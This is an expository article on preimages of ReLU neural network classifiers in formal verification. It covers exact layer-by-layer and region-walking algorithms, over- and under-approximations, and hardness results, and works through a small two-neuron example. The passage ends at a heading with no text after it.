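# Preimages of Neural Network Classifiers in Formal Verification

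## What the preimage of a class is

A neural network classifier is a program that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a camera image or the position and speed of a vehicle, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. The preimage of a class is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class. For a classifier that reads traffic signs, the preimage of "stop" contains every pixel array that the network labels as a stop sign, including arrays that no camera has recorded.

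Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves properties of a program for every input in a stated range. Testing can cover only finitely many inputs, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs. Most researchers in the field fix a set of inputs and bound the outputs that can result. To find a preimage, they work backwards from a set of outputs to the inputs that produce them.

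### Scores and the winning class

A feed-forward network is a function that applies layers one after another, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and usually passes each result z through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is on when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and off when z is negative, in which case it outputs 0. The last layer normally has no ReLU. It outputs one score, called a logit, for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

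A network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes, A and B, is enough to show all this with numbers:

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂
- z₁ = max(0, h₁) and z₂ = max(0, h₂)
- y_A = z₁ + z₂ and y_B = 1

The hidden layer comes from a worked example in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), but the output layer is simpler than the one used there. For the input (0.8, 0.1), the hidden neurons output 0.9 and 0.7, so A scores 1.6 against B's 1, and the network classifies the input as A. For (0.2, 0.1), A scores only 0.4, so the network classifies the input as B.

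The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so class i wins when y_i ≥ y_j for every other class j. These conditions are linear inequalities. With four classes, class 1 wins when y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0, y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0 and y₁ − y₄ ≥ 0, which together define a flat-sided region in the space of scores.

Definitions of the preimage differ on ties. Liu and colleagues require the winner's score to be strictly higher, while Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, use ≥. The choice usually hardly matters, because ties fill only a thin boundary between classes, but it does for Kwiatkowska and Zhang's own network, which has a second hidden layer and different outputs. They prove that y₁ ≥ y₂ for every input in the square where x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1. In a quarter of that square (where x₁ ≤ −|x₂|), both first-layer neurons are off and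 both scores equal 0, so the claim would be false with >.

Many classifiers end with softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities by replacing each y_i with exp(y_i) divided by the sum of exp(y_k) over all classes. The divisor is the same for every class and the exponential function always increases, so softmax preserves the order of the scores. For example, scores of 1.5 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38. Matoba and Fleuret therefore drop softmax when only the winning class matters, and *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) treats it as part of the training objective rather than the network. However, a condition on confidence, such as "class A gets at least 90% probability", does depend on softmax, and with three or more classes it can't be written as finitely many linear inequalities on the scores.

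### From a set of outputs back to a set of inputs

Write f for the network, D for the input domain and Y for a set of outputs, such as "A scores highest". The preimage of Y is

f⁻¹(Y) = {x ∈ D : f(x) ∈ Y}.

The preimage of an output contains every input that the network maps to it. It is defined even when many inputs share one output, so the notation f⁻¹ does not imply that the network has an inverse function.

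The input domain is a bounded region, usually a box that sets a minimum and maximum value for each input variable. Without it, a preimage could be unbounded and include meaningless inputs, such as images with negative pixel brightness. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the preimage within a given domain the restricted preimage.

For the small network, let D be the square from −1 to 1 in both inputs. An activation pattern specifies which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. Two neurons allow four patterns, and the diagonals of the square separate the regions where they occur. Under a fixed pattern, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs 0, so the network becomes a linear function plus a constant, and the inputs classified as A are easy to find.

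| Part of the square | First neuron | Second neuron | Score of A | A wins where | Area won by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right quarter | on | on | 2x₁ | x₁ ≥ 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Top quarter | on | off | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 0.25 |
| Bottom quarter | off | on | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | 0.25 |
| Left quarter | off | off | 0 | nowhere | 0 |

Each of the three regions that A wins is a polytope, a bounded region described by finitely many linear inequalities. (In the space of scores, the set where A scores highest is unbounded, so it is a polyhedron rather than a polytope.) Together the three polytopes form the preimage of A, with an area of 1.25 out of 4. The preimage is not convex, because A wins at (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) but B wins at their midpoint, (0.1, 0). Larger networks can have preimages in several separate pieces, and *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (Hess and Feuerriegel,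 2026) explicitly allows for this.

Finding such a set has several names in the literature. Kwiatkowska and Zhang class it as backward analysis and list "preimage generation" and "inverse abstraction" as synonyms. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) mentions "set inversion", and *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses "AllDNN-Verification". In work on control, the set itself is usually called a "backward reachable set", which Albool and Shoukry (2026) define by the same formula in *BernBRS*.

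### Four questions about one network

Matoba and Fleuret sort earlier work by what the user supplies and what the method computes. Here X is a set of inputs, Y is a set of outputs, and y is a single output.

| Name | Question | Example in the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does any input in X give an output in Y? | Can B win when x₁ ≥ 0.6? No. |
| Reachability | Which outputs can X give? | The whole square gives every y_A from 0 to 2, with y_B = 1. |
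| Inversion | Which inputs give exactly y? | y_A = 0 and y_B = 1 come from the whole left quarter. |
| Preimage | Which inputs give any output in Y? | "A wins" comes from the three polytopes. |

In this scheme, verification means checking that f⁻¹(Y) and X have no point in common, where Y is the set of unwanted outputs. Liu and colleagues describe the same task as showing that every input in X gives an output in a wanted set. The two versions are equivalent when the wanted set is the complement of Y. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), for example, the safety conditions hold exactly when the preimage of the violations is empty.

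Someone who has the preimage can therefore answer the verification question for any X inside the domain by intersecting two sets. A verification result covers only the X that the user chose, so it does not determine the preimage. Reachability analysis shows that A's score can fall below 1 somewhere in the square, so B sometimes wins, but it does not identify the inputs where this happens. Inversion starts from one exact pair of scores, whereas the preimage of class A includes every input for which A wins, whether by 0.1 or by 0.9.

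### What the set adds to a yes or a no

Zhang and colleagues illustrate preimages with a parking task. Four parking lots fill the quadrants of a square map that runs from 0 to 2 in each direction, and a network is trained to classify positions by lot. Lot 1 is the unit square in the lower left. An engineer could use a verifier to check whether the network outputs "lot 1" everywhere in that square. Suppose the verifier finds one position where it doesn't. The error might be a sliver along the painted line, where a slightly misplaced boundary is no surprise, or a hole in the middle of the lot. One counterexample cannot distinguish these cases, but the preimage of "lot 1" can, because it is a region that the engineer can lay over the map. It also shows errors that the original check did not cover, such as positions in lot 2 that the network assigns to lot 1.

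The preimage of a class can be more complicated to describe than the true region it approximates. Zhang and colleagues ran Matoba and Fleuret's exact method on the parking network, where each of the four lots is a square, and got preimages made of 10, 20, 7 and 15 polytopes. The counts are high partly because each activation pattern contributes its own polytope, even where the overall boundary is straight.

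Zhang and colleagues also compared their tool, PREMAP, with the verifier α,β-CROWN on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They checked whether the network makes the required choice throughout a box of states in which the pole's angular velocity runs from −1.642 to 0. After 6.9 seconds, α,β-CROWN reported that it does not. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to return two polytopes in which the network provably makes the required choice. They cover 94.9% of the exact preimage, which is the part of the box where the network makes that choice. This percentage doesn't measure how much of the box the preimage fills.

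Preimages can also replace a long list of separate checks. Matoba and Fleuret mention a suite of 45 verification tests for one aircraft collision avoidance system and propose computing the preimage of each of the system's turning advisories instead.

A preimage describes what the network does, which may differ from what it should do. Hess and Feuerriegel use "exact" to mean exact for the learned predictor, which may differ from the true function behind the data. In the parking task, the right answer is a square, which is easy to write down. But Albarghouthi observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that a task like recognising cats has no mathematical definition to compare with.

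### Which side the error falls on

For networks of realistic size, the exact preimage is usually impractical to compute, so researchers compute simpler sets that approximate it. An over-approximation is guaranteed to contain the whole preimage, and an under-approximation is guaranteed to lie inside it. In the small network, the preimage of A has an area of 1.25. The right half of the square, x₁ ≥ 0, is an over-approximation with an area of 2, and the strip x₁ ≥ 0.5 is an under-approximation with an area of 1.

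Which approximation is useful depends on what A stands for. Suppose A means "accelerate" and the engineer needs to know where the vehicle will certainly not accelerate. Every input that gives A lies in the over-approximation x₁ ≥ 0, so the vehicle will not accelerate for any input in the left half of the square, where x₁ < 0. The over-approximation proves nothing about individual inputs in the right half, because some of them, such as (0.1, 0), give B. If A is instead the correct answer and the engineer wants a region where the network is certainly right, the under-approximation x₁ ≥ 0.5 provides one.

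Confusing under-approximations with over-approximations gives false proofs. The input (0.2, 0.9) lies outside the strip, yet A scores 1.1 there and wins, so it would be a dangerous mistake to take "outside the strip" to mean "never accelerates". The over-approximation also overstates A's share of the square, giving half when the true share is just over 31%. Zhang and colleagues therefore rule out over-approximations as proof that a network gives the required output on at least a stated share of inputs.

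Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, draw the same distinction for vehicles that a neural network steers. If the target set is an obstacle, they over-approximate the set of states from which the network could drive the vehicle into it, so a vehicle that starts outside the resulting set is safe. If the target is a goal, an under-approximation is appropriate because it contains only states from which the vehicle will certainly arrive. Their method replaces the network's exact command with a range of possible commands. A state belongs to the over-approximation if some command in the range leads to the target, and to the under-approximation only if all of them do.

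Random disturbances split even the exact preimage in a similar way. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, separate the states that may reach a set under some disturbance from those that must reach it under every disturbance. They need the "may" states to prove that a system avoids an unsafe set and the "must" states to prove that it reaches a goal.

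Within the input domain, everything outside an over-approximation of the unsafe inputs is an under-approximation of the safe ones. Zhang and colleagues used this to get under-approximations from Kotha and colleagues' method, which on its own produced only over-approximations.

Approximation also explains why some verifiers return "unknown". Liu and colleagues define a method as sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does. A method is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Suppose a method uses only the half-square and the strip to check whether A wins throughout the small box where x₁ runs from 0.3 to 0.4 and x₂ from 0.8 to 1. A wins there because its score is at least 1.1. But the box lies inside the over-approximation and outside the under-approximation, so neither set settles the question and the method must return "unknown".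 It is sound but incomplete. To be complete, it would have to tighten the two sets until they settle every such box, or compute the exact preimage.

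## Exact computation, layer by layer

The small network's two neurons allow only four activation patterns, so it is easy to find the preimage of class A by checking each pattern by hand. For larger networks, Matoba and Fleuret give a procedure that computes the preimage mechanically. It starts with the set of wanted scores and works backwards through the network, replacing the current set with its preimage under each layer until it reaches the inputs.

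### A formula for each step

A network with L layers is a composition of functions: f₁ acts on the input, f₂ acts on the result, and so on up to f_L. The preimage under the whole network comes from the layers' preimages in reverse order:

f⁻¹(Y) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(… f_L⁻¹(Y) …)).

This holds because an input x belongs to f⁻¹(Y) exactly when the remaining layers send f₁(x) into Y, and the same argument applies at each later layer.

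A similar rule covers sets that come in several pieces:

f⁻¹(S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_N) = f⁻¹(S₁) ∪ … ∪ f⁻¹(S_N).

If the set breaks into pieces at one layer, the procedure can take each piece back through the earlier layers separately and collect the results at the end.

Suppose the current set consists of all y with b − My ≥ 0, where each row of the matrix M and the vector b gives one linear inequality. For a linear layer, which computes y = Wx + a, the preimage follows by substitution:

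{x : (b − Ma) − MWx ≥ 0}.

The new set has as many inequalities as the old one and is still a single piece. The calculation needs only matrix multiplication, so W does not have to be invertible or even square.

A ReLU layer is harder because it treats positive and negative values differently. Let ν be a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off, and let diag(ν) be the matrix with ν on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Under a fixed pattern ν, the layer just multiplies its input by diag(ν). The preimage of {b − My ≥ 0} is therefore the union, over all patterns ν, of the sets

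{x : b − M diag(ν)x ≥ 0, diag(ν)x ≥ 0, −diag(1 − ν)x ≥ 0}.

The first inequality is the original condition with the off neurons' values replaced by 0. The other two restrict x to the region where the pattern applies, by requiring every on neuron's value to be at least 0 and every off neuron's value to be at most 0. Two pieces can overlap only where some neuron's value is exactly 0, and the overlap is harmless because on and off give the same output there. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

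### The small network, worked backwards

The output layer of the small network multiplies (z₁, z₂) by a matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), then adds a = (0, 1). This gives y_A = z₁ + z₂ and y_B = 1. Class A wins or ties when y_A − y_B ≥ 0, which is the condition b − My ≥ 0 with b = 0 and M = (−1, 1).

For the output layer, Ma = 1 and MW = (−1, −1), so the linear formula turns the condition into −1 + z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0, or z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1. This is still one inequality, but it now applies to the outputs of the hidden neurons.

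The ReLU formula then splits the set by activation pattern. The last step handles another linear layer by replacing h₁ with x₁ + x₂ and h₂ with x₁ − x₂. Intersecting each piece with the input square gives the piece's corners.

| Pattern ν | Condition for A | Sign conditions | Corners of the piece | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1 | h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, −0.5) | 0.75 |
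| (1, 0) | h₁ ≥ 1 | h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 1), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | h₂ ≥ 1 | h₁ ≤ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 | (0, −1), (1, −1), (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 ≥ 1 | h₁ ≤ 0, h₂ ≤ 0 | none | 0 |

The areas add up to the 1.25 found earlier, or 31.25% of the square. The two triangles each share an edge with the four-sided piece, so the three pieces form a single six-sided shape. The notch in its left side makes the preimage non-convex.

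The same steps give the preimage of B, starting from y_B − y_A ≥ 0. The condition on the hidden outputs becomes z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. With both neurons off, this is 0 ≤ 1, which is always true, so the whole left quarter, with area 1, belongs to B. The other three patterns contribute areas of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. The total is 2.75, which equals the area outside the preimage of A.

### Why the result is a finite union of polytopes

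The set of scores for which one class wins is a single polyhedron. A linear layer turns each polyhedron into one polyhedron, and a ReLU layer turns it into at most 2ⁿ. A network has finitely many layers, so the procedure ends with finitely many polyhedra. Intersecting these polyhedra with the input domain makes them polytopes. Without this intersection, the four-sided piece in the example would become the unbounded region where x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ lies between −x₁ and x₁.

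*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by considering all the layers at once. It treats the input, every hidden value and the output as one long vector. For a fixed activation pattern of the whole network, each ReLU becomes a linear equation plus a sign condition, so the permitted vectors form a polyhedron. Removing the hidden values leaves a polyhedron of input-output pairs for each pattern, and the union of these polyhedra describes the network's full behaviour. Each pattern therefore contributes at most one polytope to the preimage of a class.

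### Convolution, pooling and residual blocks

Matoba and Fleuret show that most other layers in image classifiers reduce to the linear and ReLU cases. They first flatten each image into a list, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 3,072 numbers. A convolution, which slides one small set of weights across the image, is then a linear layer whose matrix repeats those weights. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of values with their mean, is also linear. Dropout and batch normalisation matter mainly during training and can be absorbed into the weights of the finished network.

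Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch. It is not linear, but it can be built from ReLUs, because

max(p, q) = q + max(0, p − q).

Max-pooling can be written with ReLUs because max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q). If p is 0.3 and q is 0.8, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 0.8. If the values are swapped, the ReLU outputs 0.5 and the result is still 0.8. Larger patches need repeated comparisons, such as three for the maximum of four values. Each comparison adds a ReLU with two possible states, so max-pooling, unlike convolution, increases the number of activation patterns.

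A residual block adds its input x to the output of its layers, computing W₂ReLU(W₁x) + x. The formulas for plain layers don't cover the added x, but under a fixed pattern ν the block multiplies x by the matrix W₂diag(ν)W₁ + I, where I is the identity matrix. Matoba and Fleuret replace diag(ν) with this matrix in the first inequality of the ReLU formula and apply the sign conditions to W₁x.

For example, in a block with a single input x, W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −2, we can find every x that gives an output of at least −0.5 by treating the neuron's two states separately. When the neuron is on (x ≥ 0), the block multiplies x by −2 + 1 = −1, so we need −x ≥ −0.5, which gives the interval from 0 to 0.5. When the neuron is off (x ≤ 0), the block returns x unchanged, so we need x ≥ −0.5, which gives the interval from −0.5 to 0. The preimage is the union of the two intervals, from −0.5 to 0.5.

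### Earlier work on the same idea

The idea of sending polyhedra backwards through a network is more than twenty years old. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, wanted to turn trained networks into rules that people could read, and recognised that this required inverting the network. (Here "backpropagation" means moving sets backwards, not the training algorithm.) Melnik and Pollack (1999) published software that extracts polytope-shaped decision regions from networks of threshold neurons, which switch abruptly between two output values.

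Maire's result attracted little attention in formal verification. Marcelo Forets and Christian Schilling, who revived it in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, suggest that it came too early. Networks in 1999 mostly used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, which Maire had to approximate with straight segments. Maire could make the extracted rules as faithful to the network as desired, but the method is exact only for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which became standard later.

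Researchers have also used preimages to study which input changes don't affect a network's output. In *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities*, Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues (2017) asked which inputs produce one exact output of a ReLU network. The answer depends on which output values are zero, because a positive output fixes the value that entered the neuron, while an output of 0 could have come from any zero or negative value.

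In the small network's hidden layer, only one input, (0.8, 0.1), gives outputs of 0.9 and 0.7. Every point on the line segment from (−0.1, 1) to (0.45, 0.45) gives 0.9 and 0, and every point in the left quarter of the square gives 0 and 0. The layer discards more information when more of its neurons are off. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018), Jens Behrmann and colleagues altered an image of the digit 3 to resemble a 6 in one version and a 4 in another while keeping the network's internal features identical, so no later layer could distinguish the three images.

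Matoba and Fleuret extended the calculation from single outputs to whole regions of scores, such as all those that result in a particular turning advisory. To draw preimages for networks with three inputs, they fixed the third input at a chosen value and added its constant contribution to the first layer's biases. This leaves a network with two inputs, whose exact preimage can be plotted as a flat slice.

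Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022), in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, returned to exact outputs and derived a formula for their preimages. If a linear layer has more inputs than outputs, their method leaves the surplus inputs free and expresses the others in terms of them. For a piecewise-linear layer, it solves one system for each combination of signs. They conclude that the method's exponential running time rules it out for large networks.

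### What Forets and Schilling added

Earlier versions of Maire's approach did not cover ReLU, because they assumed a bounded input domain, a bounded range of neuron values, or an activation function that can produce every output. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the calculation must discard the part of the set with negative values. In the small network, for example, z₁ = −2 and z₂ = 4 satisfy z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1, but no input can produce them. Forets and Schilling extended the approach to piecewise-linear activations in general. Matoba and Fleuret had already given a correct ReLU formula in 2020, so Forets and Schilling's more distinctive contributions are a simpler calculation, a public implementation in the JuliaReach toolbox, and experiments.

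The calculation is simpler when every neuron in a layer is off. The layer then outputs the zero vector for every input in the region, so the whole region belongs to the preimage if the wanted set contains the zero vector, and none of it does otherwise. Checking this directly avoids the unnecessary inequalities that come from finding the region's image, intersecting it with the wanted set and pulling the result back.

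One of their experiments uses a preimage to examine a network's behavior far from its training data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to approximate x²/20, using 100 samples with x between −20 and 20. Then they computed the exact set of inputs for which the network's output is between 100 and 105. For x²/20 itself, these inputs run from 44.72 to 45.83 and from −45.83 to −44.72. For the network, they run from 68.46 to 71.48 and from −80.88 to −77.35. The network's preimage correctly has one interval on each side of zero, but the intervals are much too far out and at unequal distances. Finding this error by testing would have required guessing which inputs to try, since no training input gives an output near 100. They also computed the preimage of all outputs of 0 or less and found it empty, which proves that this network never outputs a negative number.

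### Walking through the input space

The other exact method, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020), explores the input space directly, moving from one linear region to the next, rather than pulling a set back through the layers. A linear region is the polytope of inputs that share one activation pattern, such as a quarter of the square in the small network.

The walk begins at any point inside a region, for example (0.8, 0.1). Running the network there shows which neurons are on. This pattern determines the linear function that applies and one inequality per neuron. Here both neurons are on, so A's score is 2x₁ and the inequalities are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.

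In a larger network, most of these inequalities are redundant because the others already imply them. To test one, the algorithm removes it and uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, to check whether any point that satisfies the remaining inequalities violates it. If no point does, the inequality is redundant and is left out. The inequalities that remain after all the tests define the walls of the region.

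Each wall separates a region from a neighbouring one, unless the wall is also the edge of the domain. From the right quarter of the square, crossing x₁ = x₂ switches the second neuron off and leads to the top quarter, while crossing x₁ = −x₂ leads to the bottom quarter. The left quarter can be reached from either the top or the bottom. The algorithm keeps a list of patterns it has already seen and stops when no new neighbour remains. It reaches every region because a chain of neighbours connects any two regions in the domain.

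Crossing a wall sometimes requires switching more neurons than the one that forms it. Suppose the small network also had a second-layer neuron with input z₁ − z₂. In the left quarter, this input would be 0 everywhere, so the neuron would form no wall there. Crossing into the top quarter would make z₁ positive and turn the new neuron on as well. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022), an extended version of the work, proves which neurons must change at each crossing.

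Once the walk has found a region, one more step computes the part of the preimage inside it. If the network computes Cx + d there and the wanted scores satisfy My ≤ b, the inputs must satisfy MCx ≤ b − Md as well as the region's own inequalities. For the top quarter, the new condition is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which gives the same triangle as before. Several classes can share one walk, since only this last step depends on the wanted scores.

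### Which exact method to prefer

The walk produces finished pieces of the preimage from the start, so it has an advantage when a partial answer is useful. A layer-by-layer calculation normally produces a result only at the end, so stopping early may leave nothing usable. The walk also needs less working memory, because it can move each finished polytope to disk and keep only its pattern of ones and zeros in memory.

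Vincent and Schwager compared the walk with the fastest exact layer-by-layer method of the time on four networks from the ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance system. They checked whether each network could ever output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. The walk was faster only when a network had this fault. Two of the networks did, and the walk found an unsafe region in 0.01 seconds in each, against 6.66 and 5.45 seconds for the layer-by-layer method. The other two were safe, so the walk had to visit every region before it could stop. It took 19.72 and 31.92 seconds, about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method's 9.35 and 17.28.

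The two approaches also waste effort in different places. The walk visits only regions that some input can reach, but it visits all of them, including those that contain none of the preimage. The backward method can discard a pattern as soon as it conflicts with the wanted scores, as it did with the pattern (0, 0) for class A. But it may carry pieces back from a deep layer even though the earlier layers can't produce those values.

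The walk can skip most regions for some networks. Vincent and Schwager found that several networks they had trained to model physical systems were homeomorphisms, meaning that each output comes from exactly one input and that both the function and its inverse are continuous. The preimage of a connected set is also connected for these networks, so the walk can start inside the preimage and stay there. For ten steps of a learned oscillator model, this cut the number of regions visited from 33,946 to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one minute. A classifier with more inputs than scores cannot be a homeomorphism, because many inputs must share the same scores.

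Newer software has made the walk from one region to the next much faster. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several algorithms that move between neighbouring regions, and *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) combines that approach with a layer-by-layer structure. The first layer's neurons divide the domain into regions, and the next layer's neurons divide each region further. Each region can be divided independently of the others, so many processor cores can work at once.

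On a 64-core machine, Hyperlyve listed all 39,835 regions of an ACAS Xu network in 8 seconds, while RPM took 350 seconds and Relucent, another recent tool, took 1,212. Hyperlyve also listed 6.37 million regions of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes, and neither of the other tools finished within an hour. On a network with 236 regions, RPM was faster, taking 2.7 seconds compared with Hyperlyve's 4.6.

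Yarbrough and colleagues also report that RPM gives incorrect results when unusually many walls meet at one point. The method is exact on paper, but its implementation assumes that this does not happen. The two lines that cross at the centre of the small network's square don't cause the error, but a third line through the same point would. Such points are rare in ordinary trained networks, but the stability certificates that Hyperlyve was built to check have one at the origin by design.

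### Activations that are not piecewise linear

Both methods depend on the network being linear within each region. If the two hidden neurons of the small network squared their inputs instead of applying ReLU, A's score would be (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)², which equals 2(x₁² + x₂²), and A would win wherever x₁² + x₂² ≥ 0.5. The preimage would be the square with a round hole of radius about 0.71 in the middle. No finite union of polytopes can match this shape exactly, because the edge of the hole is curved.

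One approach is to replace a curved activation function with straight segments, as Maire did for the sigmoid. Using more segments makes the approximation closer but divides the preimage into more pieces. The result describes the approximating network, so it proves something about the original only if the approximation errs in a known direction.

Another method tracks only the range of each neuron's values. Sebastian Thrun developed this technique, validity interval analysis, to extract if-then rules from networks. A sigmoid always increases, so applying its inverse to the two ends of an output range gives the exact range of the sigmoid's input. The analysis can propagate ranges forwards and backwards through the network repeatedly, and each pass may narrow them.

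Forets and Schilling repeated one of Thrun's experiments on a network that should output a value near 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is near 1. They required both inputs to lie between 0 and 0.2 and the output to be at least 0.5. The output neuron applies a sigmoid, so its output is at least 0.5 only if the value entering the sigmoid is at least 0. That value is −4.57 times the first hidden neuron's output, plus 4.65 times the second's, plus 2.10. When both inputs are between 0 and 0.2, the first hidden output is at least 0.86 and the second is at most 0.29, so the sum is at most about −0.5. Because this is below 0, no input meets both requirements.

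Ranges ignore how neurons vary together. Forets and Schilling used them on a network with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small number instead of setting them to 0. The calculation was about 100 times faster than the exact one but gave a visibly larger set.

Albool and Shoukry work with polynomial activations, for which even the set of inputs that keep every neuron within a chosen range is generally non-convex. They compute an under-approximation and an over-approximation of the preimage, rather than the exact set, by enclosing each curved activation between two parallel straight lines.

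## The cost of exactness and what keeps it manageable

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, and each can contribute a polytope to the preimage. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

In some exact methods, the number of inequalities can also grow rapidly within each activation pattern. Nancy and colleagues solve the inequalities by Fourier-Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable by pairing every lower bound on it with every upper bound. Ten bounds of each kind become 100 inequalities, and removing the next variable can multiply them again. The running time is doubly exponential in the worst case, so they suggest computing only the part of the preimage that the user needs. Vincent and Schwager find the walls of a region by linear programming, which avoids this growth because it does not eliminate variables.

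### Deciding whether the preimage contains anything

The simplest question about a preimage is whether it contains any input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proof is an input in the preimage, and checking it means running the network once. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every other problem in NP, and nobody has found a quick method for any NP-complete problem.

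The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Katz and colleagues turn the list into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "p or q or r" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)), which is 0 if all three values are 0 and 1 if any of them is 1.
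- The last layer adds up the clause outputs. With n clauses, the sum is n only if every clause holds.

The network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, and these must not create false solutions. The extra neurons that Katz and colleagues add to prevent this don't work as printed, because at x = 0.5 they output 0, which is within the permitted range. The theorem still holds because the neurons are easy to fix. The quantity x − max(0, 2x − 1) equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above it, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. Let A's score be the sum of the clause outputs minus this quantity for each input, and let B's score be n. Then A scores at least as high as B only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. A quick test for whether A's preimage is empty would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

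### Counting what it contains

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proved that counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the proofs of a "yes" in an NP problem, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest in it. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because the count shows whether the answer is zero. Counting can also be hard when deciding is easy. For example, a computer can quickly decide whether two groups of people can be paired off when each person accepts only certain partners, but nobody knows a quick way to count the possible pairings.

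Marzari and colleagues reuse the 3-SAT network in their proof. Each satisfying choice of true and false corresponds to exactly one input, so counting the inputs also counts the satisfying choices, which is known to be #P-complete. They restrict the inputs to a grid, such as multiples of 0.001, to keep the count finite. Over continuous inputs, a preimage usually has infinitely many points, so its volume replaces the count. The hardness still carries over to computing the exact preimage, because the preimage of A in the repaired 3-SAT network is a set of isolated points, which can be counted once they are all listed.

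### Whether a preimage costs as much as one verification

Matoba and Fleuret conjectured that computing a preimage takes roughly as long as answering one verification question. They reasoned that both tasks may require going through every combination of on and off neurons. This is plausible for the worst case, and #P-completeness does not refute it, because searching all 2ⁿ patterns takes about the same time whether the goal is to find one input or collect them all.

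It can't hold for each network separately, because the preimage may be too long to write down. Suppose a network has k inputs between −1 and 1, and scores A as |x₁| + … + |x_k| and B as k − 0.5. Two ReLU neurons per input suffice, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A wins only near the corners of the domain. With two inputs, its preimage consists of four separate triangles. With 20 inputs and 40 neurons, it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 separate pieces, and an exact list needs at least one polytope for each. Yet running the network once, on the input (1, …, 1), shows that A can win. A verifier can stop at the first such input, but a preimage method has to find every piece.

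Marzari and colleagues also measured a wide gap between the time needed to verify a property and the time needed to count its violations exactly. Their exact counter uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any that violate the property and any that satisfy it. If the box contains both, the counter halves it and repeats the checks on each half. For one property of the ACAS Xu networks, a single verification took about 8 seconds when a violation existed and 74 to 85 seconds when none did. The exact count had not finished after 24 hours on any network that violated the property. On smaller networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took 196 to 234 minutes with two inputs and again ran out of time with five.

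These times are longer than computing a preimage requires. The counter can only cut boxes parallel to the axes, so along a sloping boundary it has to keep halving them until it reaches the grid spacing, whereas a polytope follows the same slope with one inequality.

Matoba and Fleuret also don't need their conjecture to be true. They wanted to replace a method that runs separate verifications for every cell of a grid over the possible positions of two aircraft. A grid with 40 divisions in each of three dimensions has 64,000 cells, so finding a preimage could take thousands of times as much computation as one verification and still take less than the grid method.

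### Why most patterns never occur

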